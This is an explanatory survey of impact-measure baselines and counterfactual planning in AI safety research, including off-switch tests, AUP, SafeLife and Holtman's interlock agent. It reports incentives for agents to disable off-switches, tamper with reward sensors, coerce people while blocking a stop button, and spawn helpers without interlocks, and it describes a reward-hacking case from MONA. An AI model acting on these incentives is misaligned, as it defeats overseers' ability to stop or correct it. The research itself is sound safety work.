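In the dish and vase tests, the penalty caused the bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the dish test and 0.98 in the vase test. Agents with a badly chosen baseline scored 0.

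Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ for each penalty and kept the one that worked best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent did not observe. A failure in their rows therefore means none of the eight values helped. A pass is weaker evidence, since designers would normally have to choose λ without that information. Both groups also used a perfect model of the environment in their planning or baseline calculations.

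Changing the baseline while keeping the same deviation measure removed the failures with the dish and the pallet, so those failures come from the baseline. The box test instead isolates a fault in the unreachability measure, which failed under all three baselines, while relative reachability and attainable utility passed under all three. In this test, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and pushing it into a corner makes it irretrievable. Whichever way the box moves, the agent ends up on the other side and can't restore the original arrangement, so unreachability gives every push the maximum penalty.

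Unreachability passed the dish test under the starting-state baseline only because the belt never runs backwards. The starting state is therefore unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and can't influence the agent.

Offsetting depends on both the baseline and the deviation measure. The agent puts the vase back only if the measure penalizes the rescue. Undiscounted relative reachability does not penalize it, because an agent with an intact vase can still reach every state in which the vase is broken. The inaction baseline passed the vase test with this measure. However, the measure also does not penalize any reversible change, however inconvenient.

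Whether an agent passes the off-switch test depends mostly on whether the impact measure counts gains as well as losses. If the agent does nothing, it will soon shut down and lose the ability to earn any auxiliary reward. Disabling the switch keeps that ability, which is a gain relative to the baseline, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize it. Turner and colleagues found that AUP failed this test when it counted only losses, even with the stepwise baseline. However, counting gains also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would want.

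Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with a starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, and suggest that this is because disabling it is irreversible. In tests by Turner and colleagues, however, the agent left it alone only when λ was above 1. The two implementations differ in several ways, so these results are weak evidence about whether an agent would accept shutdown.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

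The simplest stepwise comparison covers only one step after each action. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

Turner and colleagues calculate how far the one-step penalty can understate the effect of disabling an off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running, and the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at the first step, the one-step penalty is 1, because after a single no-op it could still disable the switch at the second. The difference from actually shutting down is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ = 0.996 they used. A version of AUP with only the one-step comparison failed the off-switch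 test.

The usual solution is inaction rollouts. A model predicts what would happen if the agent took its action and then did nothing, and what would happen if it did nothing from that step onward. The penalty depends on how the two predicted futures differ. In the example of the dropped vase, the vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent is penalized when it lets go.

Turner and colleagues compared the futures at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues averaged over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones:

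rollout value = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · V(state after k no-ops)

A permanent effect that begins k steps later has γ^k of its full weight. At γ = 0.99, the effect of breaking a vase has 98% of its full weight if the vase breaks after two steps and 37% if it breaks after a hundred.

A rollout can also predict harm that would never happen. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but only no-ops after it, so the agent cannot prepare to land. They suggest predicting what the agent's current policy would do next. The forum post *(In)action rollouts* also points out that the rollout policy doesn't have to be the no-op.

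### The open door and the red light

Krakovna and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline in their earlier work, but their 2020 paper recommends the ordinary inaction baseline. Their example is an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should close the door behind it.

With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent pays for the broken vase when it opens the door, since doing nothing more from that point would leave the door open. This happens whether or not it closes the door a moment later. Once the agent is outside, a broken vase has become the default outcome, and leaving the door open costs nothing more. Let D be the penalty for a broken vase:

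| What the agent does | Stepwise, gains and losses count | Stepwise, only losses count | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | D | D | D for every step after the vase breaks |
| Opens the door and closes it again | 2D | D | About zero after the door closes |

If the impact measure penalizes only losses, the agent has no reason to close the door, and even a small penalty for the time it takes would make leaving it open preferable. If the measure also penalizes gains, saving the vase counts as another deviation from the default, so closing the door adds a penalty that grows with λ.

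*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika, 2020) gives a driving example. An agent has to drive along a straight road, and once it accelerates, the car keeps moving at a steady speed by default. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, but running the red light then becomes the default. The agent has no incentive to stop, and would probably be penalized again if it did. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with one where the car never moved and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake.

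Stopping at the light undoes the acceleration, just as closing the door undoes the opening. The stepwise baseline treats the result of every action as the new default. This prevents the agent from putting the vase back on the belt, but it also removes the incentive to close the door or stop the car. Rollouts can't solve this because they penalize the agent in advance for a delayed effect but don't reward it for preventing that effect later. Stuart Armstrong commented on the post that the stepwise baseline also makes the agent's preferences inconsistent over time.

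Whether undoing an effect is desirable depends on the task. The door can be closed again because opening it is only a means of reaching the store, whereas getting the vase off the belt is the goal. Neither inaction baseline contains this information. The starting-state baseline gives the right incentive in both cases, but it brings back interference.

### Rewarding states in which the task stays done

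Krakovna's preferred solution is to return to the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to prevent bad undoing. Designers would reward every state in which the task is complete, rather than only the act of completing it. In the vase example, the penalty for an intact vase was 1 per step. If the agent also receives a reward of 3 for every step on which the vase is safely off the belt, keeping it there yields a net reward of 2 per step, which the agent would lose by putting it back. The inaction baseline still gives the agent a reason to close the door on its way to the store.

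Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A state in which the task is done may also contain harmful side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also outweigh the penalty for those effects. This matters most when the agent can't remove the side effects without undoing the task. If it can, removing them still lowers the penalty without reducing the reward.

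Another objection is that many tasks have no completed state. An agent that runs a factory or trades shares, for example, earns reward continually.

They also argue that continuing rewards give the agent a new incentive to avoid shutdown. With a single reward, an agent that has rescued the vase has nothing further to lose. If it instead earns a net 2 per step, it would lose 20 by being shut down with ten steps left. A measure that counts gains works against this incentive, since it penalizes an agent for staying on when the baseline agent would have shut down. But in the off-switch tests that AUP passed, the agent earned a single reward for reaching its goal, so those tests don't show whether the penalty would outweigh continuing rewards.

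The solution also makes the reward hard to design. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of a cure for cancer, which is valuable because people live longer and do more with their lives. Under the inaction baseline, these consequences are all deviations, and the reward would have to cover them to keep the agent from undoing them. Krakovna agreed that they are hard to specify and to distinguish from side effects, and thought that a solution might need information about human preferences.

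### Restarting the baseline at each reward

The same post offers an alternative for designers who can't write such a reward. They can keep the inaction baseline but restart it from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward. Rescuing the vase earns a reward, so the safe vase becomes part of the new baseline, and the agent would then be penalized for putting it back. Opening the door earns no reward, so the door stays closed in the baseline until the agent gets to the store. Likewise, the car has a reason to stop at the light as long as the reward comes only at the destination.

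Restarting the baseline at each reward works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. If the agent earned one for stepping through the door, the baseline would restart with the door open, and the agent would again have no reason to close it. With a reward at every step, the restarted baseline becomes the stepwise one.

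Effects that continue after the reward are a problem too. Suppose an agent builds a nuclear power plant, earns its reward when the plant starts, and should then clean up the pollution from construction. Restarting the baseline makes the polluted site the default. Krakovna's version adds inaction rollouts at each restart, which would penalize the agent for pollution it leaves behind, but after the penalty the agent has no incentive to clean up. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called resetting the baseline "a bit hacky" and had no good answer to which baseline is right.

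### Other ways to separate good undoing from bad

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent plans a limited number of steps and compares the plan with doing nothing for the same period. The agent can undo effects it causes within that period, such as by closing a door it opened, but has no incentive to reverse changes from long ago. They argue that late reversals do more harm because people may have made decisions that rely on the change. However, the agent with the vase needs only a few steps to put it back, so a period long enough for useful reversals may also allow harmful ones.

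Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would have to leave the consequences of reaching its goal alone and could undo everything else. The vase survives because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent would have to leave it intact. The open door comes before the goal and is not a result of reaching it, so the agent could close it. The proposal needs an accurate graph and a task with a definite goal state, and they leave tasks without one as an open problem.

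A commenter on Krakovna's post suggested comparing each possible result with the current state. Killing a pedestrian would then count as a larger change than braking, whatever the default. Turner replied that this baseline would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because it is running in the current state and letting people switch it off would be a very large change.

Ease of computation also affects the choice of baseline. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state and the no-op, so it suits standard reinforcement learning. The inaction baseline also depends on how much time has passed since the start. To avoid this time dependence, Krakovna suggests either picking one random moment from the predicted inactive future as a fixed baseline, or computing a single penalty at the start by comparing the whole plan with doing nothing. The second option requires a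 model that predicts the results of all the agent's actions, not just the no-op.

### Recent work with the stepwise baseline

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline, partly for the original reasons. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, chose it because it does not penalize the agent repeatedly for one action, or at all for not acting. Their agent crosses a grid containing vats, which it can smash to take a shortcut or free a trapped person. In the simplest layout without trapped people, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to more than 99%. But the vats don't change until the agent smashes them, and the trapped people don't move, so the test contains nothing like the wind or the moving car. The result therefore shows that the baseline works where the objection from delayed effects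 doesn't apply.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the AUP penalty to agents built on language models. Several overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules, score each action a that the agent is considering in state s, and also score a baseline action a₀:

penalty = Σ | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀) |

Here q_i is the score from overseer i. The baseline action may be doing nothing, deferring to someone else, or taking whichever action does the least harm on a known measure. Overman and Bayati justify the baseline action as a safe fallback. Their system raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after good ones, and they prove that above some value of λ the agent always takes the baseline action. Their limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes therefore depends on that action being safe.

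The formula has the same weakness as AUP in the door example. It uses absolute differences, so an action that every overseer scores far above doing nothing incurs as large a penalty as one they score equally far below it. Once an agent has started a harmful process, the penalty discourages the agent from stopping it.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison to price the risk of an agent's actions. It compares each action with a no-op from the same history, and a contract fixes in advance what counts as the no-op. Otherwise, the company running the agent could see the price first and then choose the default that made the agent's effect look smallest.

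## When doing nothing is a bad baseline

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. This is false on a highway, where an idle driving system lets the car leave its lane at the next bend. The impact measure then compares every other action with a crash.

### A crash as the default

The stepwise baseline has this problem throughout the drive because it compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing from that point on. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent could conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive option.

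The failure depends on the deviation measure. Suppose the car could still reach ten destinations after a safe bend, each worth 1 in auxiliary reward, and none after a crash. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, steering round the bend has a deviation of 10 and crashing has a deviation of 0. With a reward of 5 for finishing the trip, any λ above 0.5 makes the crash the better choice. If the measure counts only losses, steering round the bend has a deviation of 0. But so does hitting another car and continuing with three destinations in reach, because the agent can still reach more destinations than after the baseline crash.

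The ordinary inaction baseline works if the agent starts with the car parked, since a parked car harms nobody. Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver on the road, because the car is already moving in the starting state.

A commenter asked Krakovna (posting as Vika) whether an impact measure should also judge how good the baseline is. Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is there to filter out effects the agent didn't cause, and specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment. This is a fair defence when the default is what would happen without the agent. In the highway case, though, the default is a crash only because people have left the driving to the agent.

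### Never deployed or present but idle

In the same discussion, Krakovna compared doing nothing to never being deployed. If the agent is never deployed and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of its impact. The two are equivalent in many settings, but not in the car. A person would be driving if the system had never been installed, whereas nobody is driving when it is installed but idle.

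*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how the world changes without the agent separately from what each of the agent's actions would do. In its example, the world's state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, and the reward is highest near one square. Without the agent, human activity moves the position one step closer to that square 80% of the time. Once designers deploy the agent, the position changes only through the agent's actions, which include staying put.

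For one set of parameters, the world without the agent is worth about 7.8, with about 4.1 from the position people have already reached and 3.7 from their continuing work. An agent that is deployed and always stays put therefore achieves only 4.1. An agent that achieves 5 looks helpful compared with the idle agent but harmful compared with no deployment.

Marklund and colleagues treat anything below the no-agent value as harmful. To distinguish minor harm, such as a broken vase, from a catastrophe, they add a second reference, the value of events unrelated to human preferences, which is zero in this example. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance has fallen from the no-agent value toward this second reference. By this measure, the idle agent is 47% of the way to losing everything people had gained or would have gained.

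The no-agent baseline fits the ordinary meaning of impact better, but it is harder to compute. A simulator can easily insert a no-op, whereas the no-agent baseline requires predicting what people would have done without the agent. That prediction gets harder over time, as people sell their cars or forget how to drive.

### Small actions with large effects

Inaction can also fail as a baseline even when it is safe. In a chaotic environment, tiny differences grow until two histories have little in common. If a robot's step across a room eventually changes the weather, the resulting world differs greatly from either inaction baseline.

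Suppose that any movement adds 100 to the deviation because it changes the weather, and that breaking a vase adds 1 more. A task with a reward of 10 is worth doing only if λ is below 0.1, where the penalty for breaking the vase is less than 0.1, so the agent either does nothing or acts almost without constraint. Lindner and colleagues add that if the measure doesn't distinguish ordinary changes in the weather from a hurricane, lowering λ enough to permit movement also permits the hurricane.

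The problem is less serious if only unusual actions have such effects. An agent can do most jobs without firing a weapon, but it is useless if it can't move. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it foresees more of the differences. Weakening its predictions would also make it worse at avoiding real side effects.

Designers could describe the world more coarsely, for instance by using total sales instead of individual customers. But the weather is already a coarse feature, and an advanced system may choose its own description of the world. Naiff and Goel propose counting only predictable effects. Lifting a finger may change the weather, delay a conception by seconds and change who is born, but this effect wouldn't count because nobody can predict who that will be.

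Moral philosophers have a similar problem. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill argue that everyday actions have major long-run effects nobody can foresee. Combined with standard rules against doing harm, this implies, absurdly, that people should do as little as possible. They think the most promising response is to accept a highly demanding duty to benefit others in the long term. An impact measure can't adopt that response, because its purpose is to avoid spelling out what would benefit people. But it can compare the likelihood of outcomes instead of single histories. Then, if a hurricane is equally likely whether or not the robot moves, moving adds no penalty for the hurricane.

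### Comparing distributions in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley use this kind of comparison in SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, where simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step. An agent creates or removes patterns of live cells and then heads for an exit. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random.

When an episode ends, the test runs the board for another 1,000 steps without the agent and records how often each kind of cell occupies each square. It does the same for a copy of the board on which the agent never acted. The side-effect score is the earth-mover distance between the two records, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. The score is low for a pattern that moves a short distance and almost zero for a random pattern that soon grows back.

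The method requires 2,131 extra simulated steps for an episode of 131 steps, the average for an unpenalized agent on one set of levels. Random variation also makes two identical random patterns differ by about 10% with 1,000 samples. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000. Wainwright and Eckersley use the score only for testing. Training on it would require a full simulation of the environment and would fit the agent to the test.

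The method also assumes that one long run shows the same mix of states as many separate runs. This is roughly true of SafeLife's small boards, but not of a city, where a single accident can have permanent effects.

For training, they used a cheaper starting-state penalty on every changed cell. These are the results on levels where the agent had to remove patterns near fenced-in spawners:

| Penalty weight λ | Share of task completed | Damage to fragile patterns | Disruption of random patterns |
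|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone would produce a score near 0.1 in the last column. At the two middle weights, the agent destroyed newly grown patterns to keep the board close to its starting state. At the highest weight it did almost nothing. No weight in the table protected both kinds of pattern while letting the agent do its job. The distributional score detected this interference, but the experiment doesn't show how an agent trained on that score would behave.

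Changing the deviation measure may be a more practical remedy. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to large, random environments based on the Game of Life in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects. AUP measures changes in the agent's ability to earn the auxiliary reward, so it can ignore changes to the environment that don't affect that ability.

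### Agents that restrict themselves

Stuart Armstrong raises another problem with measuring what an agent could achieve. He argues that an agent with an attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalty may accept a loss to restrict its own later actions, and is therefore inconsistent over time.

In Armstrong's example, a robot stands seven steps from a red button and wants to reach a blue one. The auxiliary reward is p for reaching the red button, so AUP with the stepwise baseline penalizes each step that changes the robot's distance from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red one. A detour takes 46 steps and goes up to 30 steps away from the red button. Both routes end seven steps from the red button.

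The robot can also disable its ability to move south for more than 30 turns, without using up a turn. It then can't reach the red button until the block ends, wherever it walks in the meantime, so walking no longer changes the penalty. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 for the blue button, p = 1 and a block of 31 turns, Armstrong's formulas give:

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 2γ⁸ = 0.86 | 2(γ³ − γ⁷) = 0.50 | 0.36 |
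| Detour | 2γ⁴⁶ = 0.02 | 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) = 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Block southward moves, then go directly | 2γ⁸ = 0.86 | γ⁷ − γ³⁴ = 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does best by restricting itself, even though it never had an incentive to go south to the red button and the restriction only changes what it could have done.

Armstrong states the result for any discount factor, but with the stepwise baseline it holds only if γ is below about 0.91. At γ = 0.99, the block lowers the objective by 0.22, while the direct route lowers it by only 0.08. The formulas also discount the reward but not the penalties, and discounting both reduces the limit to about 0.87. The experiments with AUP and relative reachability used values much closer to 1, so this example would not have arisen in them.

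Armstrong extends the argument to the starting-state and inaction baselines, where it is stronger. In both, the baseline robot stays seven steps from the red button, and the real robot incurs a penalty whenever its distance differs from seven. If the real robot could keep the button exactly seven turns away at all times, it would avoid the penalty entirely, and this is worth doing at any γ below 1.

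The argument therefore covers all three baselines. The follow-up post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, traces the problem to the deviation measure. The AUP penalty depends on what the agent can do, so the agent can change the penalty by changing its abilities. A penalty that depends only on states, like SafeLife's cell counts, works as an ordinary reward and gives the agent no incentive to change its abilities for this purpose.

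One reply is that the inconsistency arises because the description of the world omits the restriction. If the state includes whether the robot can move south, the penalty becomes an ordinary reward function and the robot is formally consistent. Armstrong accepts this but points out that the robot would still put itself in a state where moving south does nothing.

A reader of the follow-up post doubted that such free actions exist outside the agent's normal set of actions, and noted that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. An outside system could calculate it as if the robot were unrestricted. But if that system accepts reports about the robot's abilities, the robot could promise never to take a penalized action and have the penalty removed. Designers can prevent this by refusing to adjust the penalty for self-imposed limits, though they would first have to detect those limits.

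### Substitutes for the no-op

Comparing each outcome with the current state would work well in the highway example, since the car is intact now. Turner is drawn to this idea even though it creates an incentive to avoid shutdown.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a policy known to be safe. For a car, this might be to stay in lane, slow down and stop on the hard shoulder. An expert can write such a fallback for one well-understood machine, but doing so takes time and isn't always feasible. They say that finding safe baselines for continuous-control tasks is an open problem that designers must solve before using impact measures there.

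Turner also suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent normal behaviour and using it in the stepwise baseline instead of the no-op. AUP would then improve on this simple policy. A driving agent would have a reasonable default at every bend, but the impact measure would depend on a learned reference policy, as in KL-regularized training. If the simple policy wasn't trained on icy roads, its default there may be no safer than doing nothing.

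The state of the world also contains evidence about what people want. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) assumes that people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been walking around it. Krakovna thinks agents could learn such preferences without explicit human input and use them to weight different kinds of change.

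This would make the penalty more selective and could help distinguish a hurricane from a breeze. But it can't replace the baseline, because a list of what people value doesn't show which changes the agent caused. The evidence is also incomplete. People live with many things they haven't been able to change, such as diseases, and an agent shouldn't conclude that they want to keep them.

### Preference shifts under a random recommender

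Recommender systems change their users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that raise engagement by shifting people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. To judge such shifts, designers need to know how preferences would have developed otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues consider two references for a recommender system. The first is users' initial preferences, a starting-state baseline they call crude because people's tastes change anyway. The second is how preferences would shift if the recommender picked items at random. Ideally they would compare with users who could see and weigh all the available content. No such users exist, but random selection at least removes the system's influence over what people see.

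They trained recommenders on simulated users. Some were myopic, maximizing immediate engagement, and others maximized engagement over the long term. The penalized versions maximized the equally weighted sum of the three scores in this table, which ask how engaging the chosen items are under different preferences:

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
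|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender is the best of the four by ordinary engagement but the worst by either reference. Both references rank the four systems in the same order, with the penalized long-term recommender first, so a designer would pick the same system using either one. But training always combined the two references, so the results don't show what a recommender would learn from just one.

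The agreement may also depend on the simulated users, who move toward preferences they expect the available content to satisfy. With random recommendations, they drifted in the opposite direction from where the unpenalized recommenders pushed them. If most of the catalogue appealed to a single taste, random selection would itself push people toward that taste, and the penalty would treat the push as natural. Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender to approximate having no recommender, but it has its own effects on users.

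In practice, designers would have to estimate these shifts from past behaviour. When Carroll and colleagues did so with a learned model of users, their estimates were far too favourable to the unpenalized long-term recommender. They estimated its score against the random reference at 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. The penalized version still ranked higher, but a designer who rejected only negative scores would have accepted the most manipulative system.

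### Inaction for language-model agents

The no-op is less clear for agents that act by writing text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such agents often have no fixed list of actions, so the environment has to interpret whatever they write. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the no-op. An empty reply is harmless at the start of a conversation, but it leaves a website offline if the agent has shut down the old database and not yet started the new one.

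Two tests from 2026 offer more than one default. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) starts from a saved point in an agent's work and changes only what happens next, as the stepwise baseline does. Its nine options include blocking the operation, asking for approval, referring the matter to a person and restoring an earlier state. In the database example, blocking the next operation would leave the website offline, but restoring the earlier state would bring it back.

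In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), an agent chooses among checking the requirements before acting, acting at once and doing nothing. The test then replays the same choice in two worlds that differ in one fact, such as whether someone has given approval. A safe completion requires the agent to both finish the task and follow the rules, so an agent can't earn one by doing nothing.

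## Counterfactual planning and the choice of imagined world

Like an impact measure, a counterfactual planner uses a world that differs from the real one in a chosen fact. An impact measure compares results with those in that world, but the planner searches for its best action there and then takes that action in the real world.

### The learning world and the planning world

Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. One shows the learning world, where the agent acts. After every step, it records the old state, its action and the new state. A learning system turns these records into a function L, which predicts the next state for any state and action. L approximates S, the way the world really responds.

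The planning world is a simulation that the agent rebuilds at every step from the current state, a reward function R and L. The agent finds the policy that earns the most reward in the simulation, takes that policy's first action in the learning world and records the result. Designers alter part of the simulation before the agent plans in it.

Nothing keeps the agent's behavior close to this reference, and no bound like 1/q limits how unusual its actions can be. If an action that no person has ever taken scores best in the planning world, the agent takes it. The reference instead determines which consequences count. Once designers remove a consequence from the planning world, the agent has no direct reason to cause or prevent it, however well it optimizes, but it still optimizes at full strength over everything that remains.

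### Four altered planning worlds

| Agent | What the planning world changes | What the agent has no direct reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon agent | Time ends after N steps | Start plans that pay off only later |
| Agent with safety interlocks | The stop button and other interlocks don't stop the agent | Keep people from stopping it |
| Agent with an input terminal | The current reward function applies permanently, whatever people enter later | Control what people enter |
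| Counterfactual oracle | People see a blank screen instead of the answer | Give answers that make themselves come true |

The short-horizon agent replans at every step, so its horizon moves forward and it can act indefinitely. With N = 10, it never builds a machine that would yield its first reward after 12 steps. Holtman expects the short horizon to make the agent easier to oversee and mistakes in R about the distant future less important. But if R rightly penalizes pollution that appears after 12 steps, the agent ignores the pollution until it may be too late to prevent it.

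*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar agent that learns by training instead of planning and has a horizon of one step. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write test cases that all had the same correct output, which made the second step trivial. When training rewarded each step only for its own result, the model no longer gained reward by making the test cases easy. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Because the agent's one-step horizon left it without foresight, an overseer judged how useful each step would be later. When that judgement depended on actual outcomes, the agent could again learn to cheat over several steps.

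The input terminal lets people replace the agent's reward function while it runs. Holtman first shows why this is dangerous for an ordinary planner. Suppose the planner gets a reward of 1 per paperclip, and can use a step either to make 10 paperclips or to enter a new reward function that gives 10^10000 at every later step. Entering the new function yields nothing on that step, but the later reward is so large that even a 1% chance of winning a fight over the terminal would make the fight worthwhile. In the altered planning world, the current function keeps determining the reward, so an agent that entered another one would give up 10 paperclips and gain nothing. When people do enter a new function, the agent uses it in its next planning world.

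The counterfactual oracle's only actions are the answers it displays. It chooses the answer that best predicts what would happen if it displayed nothing, so it can't improve its score by causing a bank run with a forecast of one.

### Why the interlock agent leaves the stop button alone

This agent has three interlocks, which stop it when someone presses an emergency button, when it has run for a set time, or when its expected reward in the planning world passes a limit. The third is meant to detect a sudden increase in the agent's power.

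An ordinary planner predicts that it will earn nothing after someone presses the button. If guarding the button costs less reward than it saves, the planner guards it. For Holtman's agent, the calculation is different:

1. In the real world, pressing the button switches the agent from "go" to "stop", and from then on it takes only the no-op.
2. The planning world contains the button and the people who may press it, but a press there leaves the simulated agent free to act as before.
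3. Preventing a press therefore saves no reward in the planning world. Guarding the button still takes time and resources, so the best plan leaves it out.
4. The agent takes the first action of that plan in the real world, and so doesn't guard the real button.
5. If someone presses the real button, a mechanism outside the planner stops the agent.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this effective disbelief. The agent behaves as if a certain event could never happen, though it may still predict the event accurately elsewhere in its software.

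One objection is that a clever enough agent would notice that the interlocks limit its reward and remove them. Holtman replies that only the simulated agent maximizes R. The real agent carries out a policy, and we could call it rational only by inventing a reward for following that policy, which would make any behaviour rational. This reply is convincing as long as the planner is the only part of the system that pursues a goal, but it doesn't cover a learning system that has developed goals of its own.

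### Incentives that remain

Holtman concedes that the agent may have indirect reasons to control the button. For example, it might consider threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. An accurate model of those people may predict that the threat works better if they can't reach the button, presumably because they still believe the button works. Blocking the button then becomes part of the best plan. If people would always get to the button first, the agent has no reason to try. The limit on expected reward might also stop it, since successful coercion would be expected to produce a great many paperclips. If neither safeguard works, Holtman accepts that the agent is unsafe.

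The agent may also damage a safeguard for reasons unrelated to being stopped. The input-terminal agent is indifferent to the terminal's future signal, but it could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap metal nearby. Random exploration could also break an interlock. The agent may also build a second agent to help it. Giving the helper interlocks would earn no reward in the planning world, so the helper probably won't have them, and the stop button would stop only the first agent. Holtman describes this problem as unsolved.

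Another danger is that the agent tampers with the sensor that counts paperclips, or with the computer that reads the sensor. Holtman proposes capping the reward at each step, which limits the total to some amount B, and penalizing any detected intrusion into a protected zone around the hardware. With a penalty of 200B, a plan with a 99% chance of going undetected has an expected penalty of 2B, more than the agent could gain. Such a large penalty could also lead the agent to build wasteful or dangerous defences around the zone. The cap can also interfere with the interlock on expected reward. Because expected reward can't exceed B, the interlock never triggers unless its limit is below B.

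### Which fact the designers change

When designers change one fact in the planning world, everything else in it may respond. In the input-terminal agent's planning world, the terminal doesn't work, so people who see the agent pursuing a flawed goal can't correct it and may attack the agent. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, simulated such a conflict with an earlier design that behaves identically. The real agent may therefore prepare for attacks that real people, whose terminal works, have no reason to make.

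Designers could also give the simulated people powerful weapons, which would make most agents less likely to start a fight. Holtman warns that this could make an input-terminal agent more dangerous, probably because it already expects the simulated people to attack. Hiding some of people's real weapons from the planning world works better for this agent.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the oracle's blank screen for a different reason, arguing that the answer describes the wrong world once someone reads it. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. Announcing either 10% or 90% would make that forecast correct. The blank-screen forecast gives the startup's chance of success if nobody had seen a forecast, but she and her investors have now seen one.

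If the oracle is asked for an answer that stays true after people read it, it can choose between 10% and 90%, and its choice influences the company's future. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule. For warnings, though, the blank-screen answer is often the useful one. People ask about a coming flood so they can prevent the damage, and a forecast that already assumed their response might make that response look unnecessary.

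### Errors in the rest of the model

The planning world is useful only if its unaltered parts are accurate. Holtman calls a learning system reasonable if L eventually comes close enough to S, by a test that depends on the application. Fitting the recorded data isn't enough. For example, L might predict the agent's movements from a simulated copy of its computer instead of from the action under evaluation. Such a model would fit the record perfectly, because the computer's output and the agent's action always matched in the past. But the planner could no longer compare actions, and the simulated computer might include the interlocks that designers had removed. Holtman relies on random exploration and a preference for simpler models to prevent this.

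A more accurate model also has a disadvantage, since it can reveal new ways to tamper. A planner can plan to rewire a sensor only if its model includes the wiring, and a detailed model may also show that the easiest way to reach the wiring is through the hardware that holds the interlocks.

The altered fact may also be one that the learning system has never observed. The oracle has to predict how people react to a blank screen, although in the learning world they always see an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid this by occasionally hiding the answer for real. An automatic system then checks it against what happens, and the oracle earns reward only on those occasions:

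reward = I · score(answer, outcome), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise

The oracle therefore learns from real cases of the world it has to predict. But people must do without some answers, and they can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first answer is hidden. If they did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Holtman's alternative is to learn from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question.

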